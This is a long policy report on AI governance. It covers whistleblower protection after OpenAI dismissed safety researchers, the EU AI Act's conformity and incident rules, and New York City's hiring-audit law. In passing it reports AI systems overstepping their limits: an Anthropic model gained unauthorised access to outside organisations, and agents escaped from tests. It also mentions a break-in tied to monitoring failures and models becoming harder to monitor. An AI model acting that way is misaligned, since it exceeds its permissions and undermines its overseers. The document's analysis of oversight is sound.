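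Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, because Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did, and California has since made further allegations in court. The claim is more accurate for an incident that stays inside one company, where the only witnesses are its employees.

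Other professions protect people in such positions by not leaving their dismissal to the managers they examine. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, for example, give the board a say in removing the head of internal audit. At OpenAI, by contrast, Korbak says that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The letter went to the board's committee only after he and his two colleagues had lost their jobs.

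David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left voluntarily around the same time. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to *Digital Market Reports*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Shelving the model supports the claim about slowing down, but it doesn't address the complaint about culture, which concerns how the company treats people who bring it bad news.

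### What protects employees who speak up

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against some of these employees for reporting certain dangers, or from using a policy or contract to prevent such reports. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes most of a safety team but not contractors or engineers in other departments. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

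The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, other AI companies or outside evaluators. An employee who gives METR more than the company has approved is not protected by this part of the law, even if the information is alarming, but one who sends the same information to the attorney general may be. Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with outsiders therefore seem to fall outside these provisions, and accidentally opening an email is not a report. The letter describes no report to the attorney general.

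An employee whose report qualifies has fairly strong protection. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would then have to give its reasons in far more detail than it did in its post. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee on the investigation every month, and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter.

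This channel lets staff reach the board without going through their managers, but a quarter is a long time when only about six weeks separated the first warning at OpenAI from the break-in at Hugging Face. The narrow definition of catastrophic risk is also a problem, because the break-in fell far short of it. To be sure of protection, an employee who had predicted the break-in exactly, in writing, might have had to argue that the company was violating its own published framework.

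Company policies can protect reports that the law does not, such as those about smaller dangers or to other recipients, but they are easier to ignore. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing, and five responded: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. The institute's index judges each company's written policy separately from its record. Meta's policy, for example, scored reasonably well, but the index found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways.

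OpenAI had a similar problem in 2024, when journalists revealed that departing employees risked losing their shares if they refused to sign such an agreement. It dropped the requirement, and the three researchers were able to publish a four-page letter criticising the company a week after losing their jobs. Their experience exposes a different gap, in that whistleblowing policies protect people who report wrongdoing, but safety researchers mostly exchange information with outsiders as part of their ordinary work and need to know beforehand what they may share. The letter asks OpenAI to put this in writing, which would take little effort and make it easier to discipline people who break the rules.

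### Whether safety staff should stay

On the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Events at OpenAI offer some support for this. Executives rejected warnings about monitoring in the months before the break-in, and safety staff had no formal power to overrule them. Safety researchers also help their employers in ways they may not intend, because their work makes models more reliable and therefore easier to sell, and their presence reassures customers and politicians. METR, government institutes and regulators are short of people who understand frontier models, and a researcher who moves there can criticise a developer without depending on it for a salary. Before joining OpenAI, Wang and Balesni had worked outside the developers, at the AI Security Institute and Apollo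 Research, which tests models for deception.

Outside researchers would have less to work with if nobody inside were willing to help them. Insiders ran the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and supplied METR's evidence in August. Researchers who leave lose access that no new employer can restore. Their replacements will probably care less about safety, and OpenAI will release its models anyway. Korbak and colleagues had more reason than most to recommend leaving, but they instead asked their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

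For now, staying seems better for people whose work can delay a release or show evidence to outsiders, and leaving seems better for those whose warnings have no effect. The case for leaving would be stronger if regulators or auditors gained a legal right to see what insiders see. It would also be stronger if OpenAI's staff concluded from the dismissals that they could be fired for helping an outside evaluator, since that help is a large part of the reason to stay.

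Employees also have more power together than alone, because executives can replace three researchers fairly easily but would struggle to replace several hundred. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within days. The same threat would work just as well in support of a safety demand. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees have signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which popularised Wang's term "pacing".

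## The EU AI Act: product safety rules and the AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a company to stop offering an AI model in Europe, a power that SB 53 does not give California. The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, grants this power and contains two different sets of rules. One is modelled on the EU's older product safety laws, such as those for lifts and medical devices, and covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The other covers general-purpose models and adds duties for the most capable ones. National authorities enforce most of the product rules, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for models.

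The rules for models apply today, but most of the rules for sensitive uses do not. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year or more. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have applied.

### Which systems are high-risk

The product rules mainly concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

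A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be used in one of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. Or it may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. The Omnibus excluded components that only make a product more convenient or efficient, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

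The duties fall mostly on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A provider can claim an exemption for a system in one of the eight areas if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a standard format. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database before selling it, and authorities can ask to see the reasons. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as most software for ranking job applicants does.

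### Conformity assessment step by step

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. For a company that sells CV-sorting software, the process would run as follows:

1. The company builds the software to meet the requirements. It must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, let a human oversee the system, and make it accurate and secure. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how staff design, test and correct the product.
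2. It writes technical documentation on the design, the data, the tests and the known limits, in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the software complies.
3. It carries out the conformity assessment, either by itself or with a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (the two letters found on toys and kettles across Europe) and registers the software.
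5. After the sale it monitors how the software performs and reports serious incidents. A market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale, can demand the documentation and order the company to fix or withdraw the software.

Most high-risk systems in the eight areas can go on sale without review by an outside assessor. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an annotated copy of the provision, providers in seven of the eight areas follow a procedure called internal control. Under this procedure, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the product the way the documentation describes.

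Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body must review the quality management system and the documentation. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which is the same weakness as when a company picks its own auditor. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority carries out the review instead.

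AI in a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure. Medical device law already requires a notified body to assess a surgical robot, for example, and the same assessment also covers the AI. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards, and the Omnibus confirms that they keep this option when they add high-risk AI. To use it, they must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements.

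The CE marking on a CV sorter will therefore mean that the company itself claims the product complies. That claim carries some weight because a false one can lead to a fine, but the marking does not show employers that the product was independently tested.

VDE, a German engineering association that also certifies products, notes that a provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned and documented the change beforehand. This could become a heavy burden for providers whose software is built on general-purpose models, which developers update every few months. The exception for planned changes also gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. FPF's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) separately covers exceptional cases in which an authority can allow a system onto the market before the assessment is complete,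 for example to protect public security or people's lives.

### "Systemic risk" and "serious incident"

General-purpose models do not go through this procedure and carry no CE marking. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk".

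The Act defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must come specifically from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely, as when thousands of businesses build products on one flawed model.

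In practice, the classification usually depends on computing power. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Operations are easy to count but don't measure danger, so this power matters more as developers learn to train strong models with fewer operations.

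The provider of a model with systemic risk has four extra duties. It must evaluate the model, including by having people attack it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition of a serious incident. An AI system must malfunction or be involved in an incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

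- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

None of these requires 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does. The third is especially broad, since an attack that exposes people's personal data could qualify under EU privacy law. But the definition applies only once harm or a breach has occurred. It does not cover agents that escape from a test and are stopped before they do any damage, although regulators would learn a lot from such a case.

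### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states the duties for models in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk.

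Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework and decides beforehand how much risk it will accept. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. By the time it releases a model, it must normally send the AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires developers to publish similar documents, but the state does not receive a report justifying the remaining risk of each model.

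The Code also defines "without undue delay" in days. A company has two days to make a first report if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. If the Hugging Face break-in counted as a serious breach and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July 2026, a first report was due by 25 July. SB 53, had it applied, would have allowed ten more days.

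The chapter makes independent external evaluation the normal rule. Besides testing a model itself, the company must have qualified outsiders evaluate it for each systemic risk. They need expertise in the subject and experience of testing models, and they must be able to keep information secure. There are two exceptions:

- **A similarly safe or safer model.** The company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is no more dangerous in that respect than one that has already been through the process or was on sale before the Code appeared. The new model must do no better on relevant tests of capability, and the company must know of no other difference that could increase the risk. A company's most capable new model will rarely qualify.
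- **No suitable evaluator.** The company is also excused if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone. A public call open for 20 working days is the Code's example of an adequate search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for a failed search is the more worrying one. Few organisations can test frontier models, and the company decides who is qualified and what terms to offer. A company that offers poor access could find no one willing to do the work and go ahead without them. It would have to explain the failed search to the AI Office, which could object, but only if its staff knew enough about the search to see why it had failed.

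### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses the AI Office access can be fined, whereas METR's investigators had to accept OpenAI's terms in August.

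Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that these powers began on 2 August 2026 and allow the Commission to evaluate models before release. However, a company can release a model without waiting for an evaluation. In this respect the Act is stricter with a CV sorter built on the model, which will need a completed conformity assessment before it goes on sale.

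The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, while SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the same ceiling for most violations involving AI systems, and 7% or €35 million for practices that the Act bans.

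The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office has broader powers over these systems. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. The right of entry applies only in the EU, so it would not cover a research network in California.

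### What applies now

The Omnibus moved the dates for high-risk systems, as the table shows. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, and rules for approving notified bodies |
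| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over models, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight listed areas (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Many older systems will be exempt even after these dates. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

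### One company under both sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sells a CV sorter built on it. The model falls below California's threshold but above the EU's. The company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents, and all these duties apply now. If it has signed the Code, it must also look for outside evaluators and send the AI Office its report. It can then release the model without waiting for a reply.

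The company has no high-risk duties for the CV sorter yet. If it first sells the sorter in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it may never have any, unless public authorities are meant to use the sorter. If it first sells the sorter in January 2028, it must complete the five steps above. It will carry out the conformity assessment itself, because employment is one of the seven areas that use internal control.

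The company made both the model and the tool, so it answers to the AI Office for both. A rival that rents the same model to build a similar tool would answer to a national market surveillance authority, and so would an employer that uses either tool. If the CV sorter unlawfully rejected older applicants, that would probably be a serious incident because it would breach EU rules against discrimination. The company would report it to the AI Office, which would inform the authority in the company's home country.

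By contrast, a company whose system reads people's emotions from their faces would probably need an outside assessor, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics. If the AI Office supervises the company, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, but the company still pays. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions.

### Enforcement so far

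The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The Act's article on models, however, obliges the provider to reply, so the title may understate the provider's duty.

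Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU's requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies at first. Euractiv had also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, a step California's SB 53 did not require.

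The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, identifies the companies and two incidents: the Hugging Face break-in, and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

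Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, which could exclude OpenAI's unreleased research model. But OpenAI sells a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. The Act also requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission seems to have a sound legal basis for asking how OpenAI tests and monitors the models it sells in Europe. It would have more trouble punishing OpenAI for the conduct of the research model, and ordering a recall of that model would achieve nothing because it was never on sale.

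In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had announced no fine and no order to restrict or recall a model, though four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind.

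### Delay, assessors and the voluntary code

The postponement can be criticized from opposite directions. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, which gave the EU more time without fixing the problem. Someone worried about biased hiring software would object that job applicants must wait another 16 months for protection. The European Parliament answered in its press release *AI Act* (2026) that the changes help companies comply and keep the law's main provisions.

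The practical case for a delay was strong. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what terms like "accurate" and "robust" required. The exemption for older systems is harder to defend, because it rewards companies for selling products before the deadline and leaving them unchanged.

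The shortage of assessors has the same origin. The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement partly on member states for being slow to set up the authorities and procedures for conformity assessment. To speed things up, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them for now, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies can apply for approval under the AI Act and the relevant product law at once. They must apply by 28 January 2028, which leaves national authorities about six months to process the last applications before the rules for products start.

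Most systems in the eight areas need no outside assessor, which limits how much a shortage of assessors would disrupt the Act. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. If few firms enter the market because little outside assessment is compulsory, the shortage becomes a reason not to require more.

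The rules for models depend heavily on the voluntary Code. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it does not give a company their main legal benefit, a presumption that it complies with the law. As of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. A company that does not sign the Code still has the same duties under the Act. Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not sign, so it must show by some other adequate means that it fulfils them.

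Uuk's newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

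The AI Office already has the legal power to do most of this, but it needs people who can examine a frontier model and recognise a misleading answer. It has a contract with METR. The Omnibus also entitles it to "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget negotiations.

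## New York City's hiring law: what happened when AI audits became compulsory

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, and to publish the results. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the maker of a CV sorter will usually be able to assess its own product. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It therefore has the longest record of how employers, auditors and a regulator behave when an AI audit is compulsory.

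### Which tools the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. It applies to jobs at a New York office, even part-time, and to remote jobs attached to one. It does not apply when an employer uses the same software to search a database of CVs and invite people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates.

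The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The rules limit this phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way.

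The law can cover one employer and not another even if both use the same CV-scoring tool. It covers an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision, and an interview and a written test 30% each. An employer that gives the interview 40%, and the score and the test 30% each, needs no audit. Applicants never see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

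The law places duties on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors that build the tools. Most vendors are outside the city, and the city has no power over them.

### Who counts as independent, and what employers publish

An auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rules disqualify anyone who was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Auditors don't need a licence, and DCWP doesn't keep a list of approved auditors. The employer or vendor can choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

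Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of an audit from the past year on the careers section of its website. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

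The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows large differences between groups can keep using the tool, although the employer may face a claim under separate anti-discrimination laws.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit depends on two simple calculations:

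- **Selection rate** = the number of people in a group whom the tool selects ÷ the number in that group who applied
- **Impact ratio** = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

DCWP's rules include an example with 2,571 applicants. The table shows three of its 14 groups that combine sex with race.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
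|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines on hiring, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may disadvantage a group, intentionally or not. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination. In the example, the ratio for Black men is just above 0.8 and the ratio for Native American women is just below it.

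The ratio for Native American women is very unstable because it depends on 17 people. It would be 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them and 0.68 if it had selected one fewer. Selecting one more or one fewer Black man would change that group's ratio by less than 0.01, though one fewer would push it just under 0.8.

Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in this example means 51 people or fewer. They must still report the group's size and selection rate and justify the omission. The rule leaves out some meaningless numbers, but it mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the results. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason.

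When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may differ from the median. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for that decision is 0.33.

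### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure whether a tool finds good employees. Software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. DCWP's rules include the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and its auditor does not have to establish whether people with high scores do the job better.

The audit's ratio alone can't show whether a difference between groups is justified, because an employer can defend a low ratio more easily if the tool measures a skill that the job requires. The required audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

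The figures may have little to do with the employer that publishes them. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer using it for the first time need not contribute any. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that DCWP's example seems to merge data from different positions and employers. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for one job, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for another. The ratio is 0.5 for women in the first job and 0.5 for men in the second, but it is 1 for both sexes when the data are combined.

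Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and DCWP has set no requirements for that test data. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used it. Some of these audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which carry no information about the tool.

Missing information is a more common problem. In DCWP's example, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were women the tool rejected, the ratio for women would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. If all 250 were Black applicants the tool rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51.

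Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83% of audits. They calculated that 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8 in the worst case. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would be 28%. The researchers acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, but even the milder one leaves a lot of doubt about results that look acceptable.

### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

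In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues tested how easily a job seeker could find the documents the law requires. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of 511, most of which had hired recent Cornell University graduates. They had 155 students search the employers' websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything.

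The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 had published a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a visible audit report might not use such a tool, or might give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It might also be unaware of the law, still be waiting for an auditor, be withholding a completed audit, or have posted one somewhere hard to find. An employer without a visible notice might send notices by email, which the law allows.

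Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that publish audits but cannot work out how many are required to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers probably hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors in a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold a low ratio, because fines for a full year of daily violations would come to at most $547,500, while publishing the ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

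A larger collection of audits suggests that employers do not hide every bad result. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, gathered 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

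Some auditors in the same collection badly misapplied a simple formula. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the group selected most often. The researchers also found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

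### What auditors said about the law

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts in the first months of enforcement. Most liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well as an auditing mechanism. Their main complaint was the definition of a covered tool, which one called a source of "huge loopholes". People who knew how the city had drafted the rules said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Auditors often had to start by helping a client decide whether it needed an audit, even though they had a financial interest in the answer.

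The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing the problems it found, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several did more than one of these. US law bars accountants from selling certain other services to companies whose books they audit, but New York's rules contain no such ban. Some interviewees thought that working closely with clients improved the data and therefore the audit. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice.

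A few employers had another department of the same company do the audit and treated the audit as independent. The rules seem to forbid this, since they disqualify anyone who works for the employer.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The auditor also said it would be easy to choose rows of data "that would give stellar results", though they would never do it. Others said that auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which DCWP prohibits. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women.

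In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) trace such problems to the rules, which leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that helped run the interviews, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside auditing that made hiring fairer.

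That verdict is fair, but the law had some good effects. One auditor said audits had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss them more openly. A company in the survey by Wright and colleagues had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

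DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. The hotline misrouted 75% of the calls about hiring tools, so those calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

DCWP had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the method. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could have caught employers that published nothing.

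DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations in the review.

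The reply is weakest on the extent of non-compliance. DCWP seldom looked for a widespread problem and most test complaints never reached it, so it was unlikely to see evidence of one. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could act without a complaint and rarely did.

Both accounts of the review come from firms with a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. DLA Piper advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in the collection by Gerchick and colleagues. The two accounts agree on the main findings.

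### What has changed since

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's note to clients, reports that DCWP Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, has more money and staff and is taking a more aggressive approach to enforcement. DCWP also handles many other consumer and labour matters, so these changes are a reason to expect more action on hiring tools but don't show that it is happening.

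The City Council has also taken up the subject again. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. In October the council held what the city called the world's first hearing of its kind on AI oversight, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). These steps could lead to a better law, but they do not change what auditors measure or let anyone else decide which employers need an audit.

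### Lessons for audits of frontier developers

Null compliance would be a much smaller problem among frontier developers. New York has many thousands of employers, and nobody knows which of them use covered tools. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and California and the EU identify them largely by computing power. If one of them failed to publish a required audit, researchers and journalists would notice quickly. Frontier developers also hold most of the evidence about their own models, so an auditor would not usually have to get it from a separate vendor.

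Companies could still interpret the rules in their own favour. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself whether a safeguard in its framework applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, much as a New York employer decides whether its software "substantially assists" a decision.

New York's experience with auditors and enforcement is more directly relevant to frontier developers. A ban on financial interests did not stop auditors from selling advice to the companies they audited, and it would not stop them at a frontier developer either. DCWP missed most of the potential problems in audit reports whose figures were calculated by simple division. A regulator would need far more expertise to judge an audit of whether a model might deceive its developer.

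A developer would have a similar reason to keep bad results private, since they could become evidence in a lawsuit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies register a compliant audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and that the regulator keep all audits in a public archive. Both ideas would be fairly easy to apply to a few large developers, although some details would have to stay secret for security reasons.

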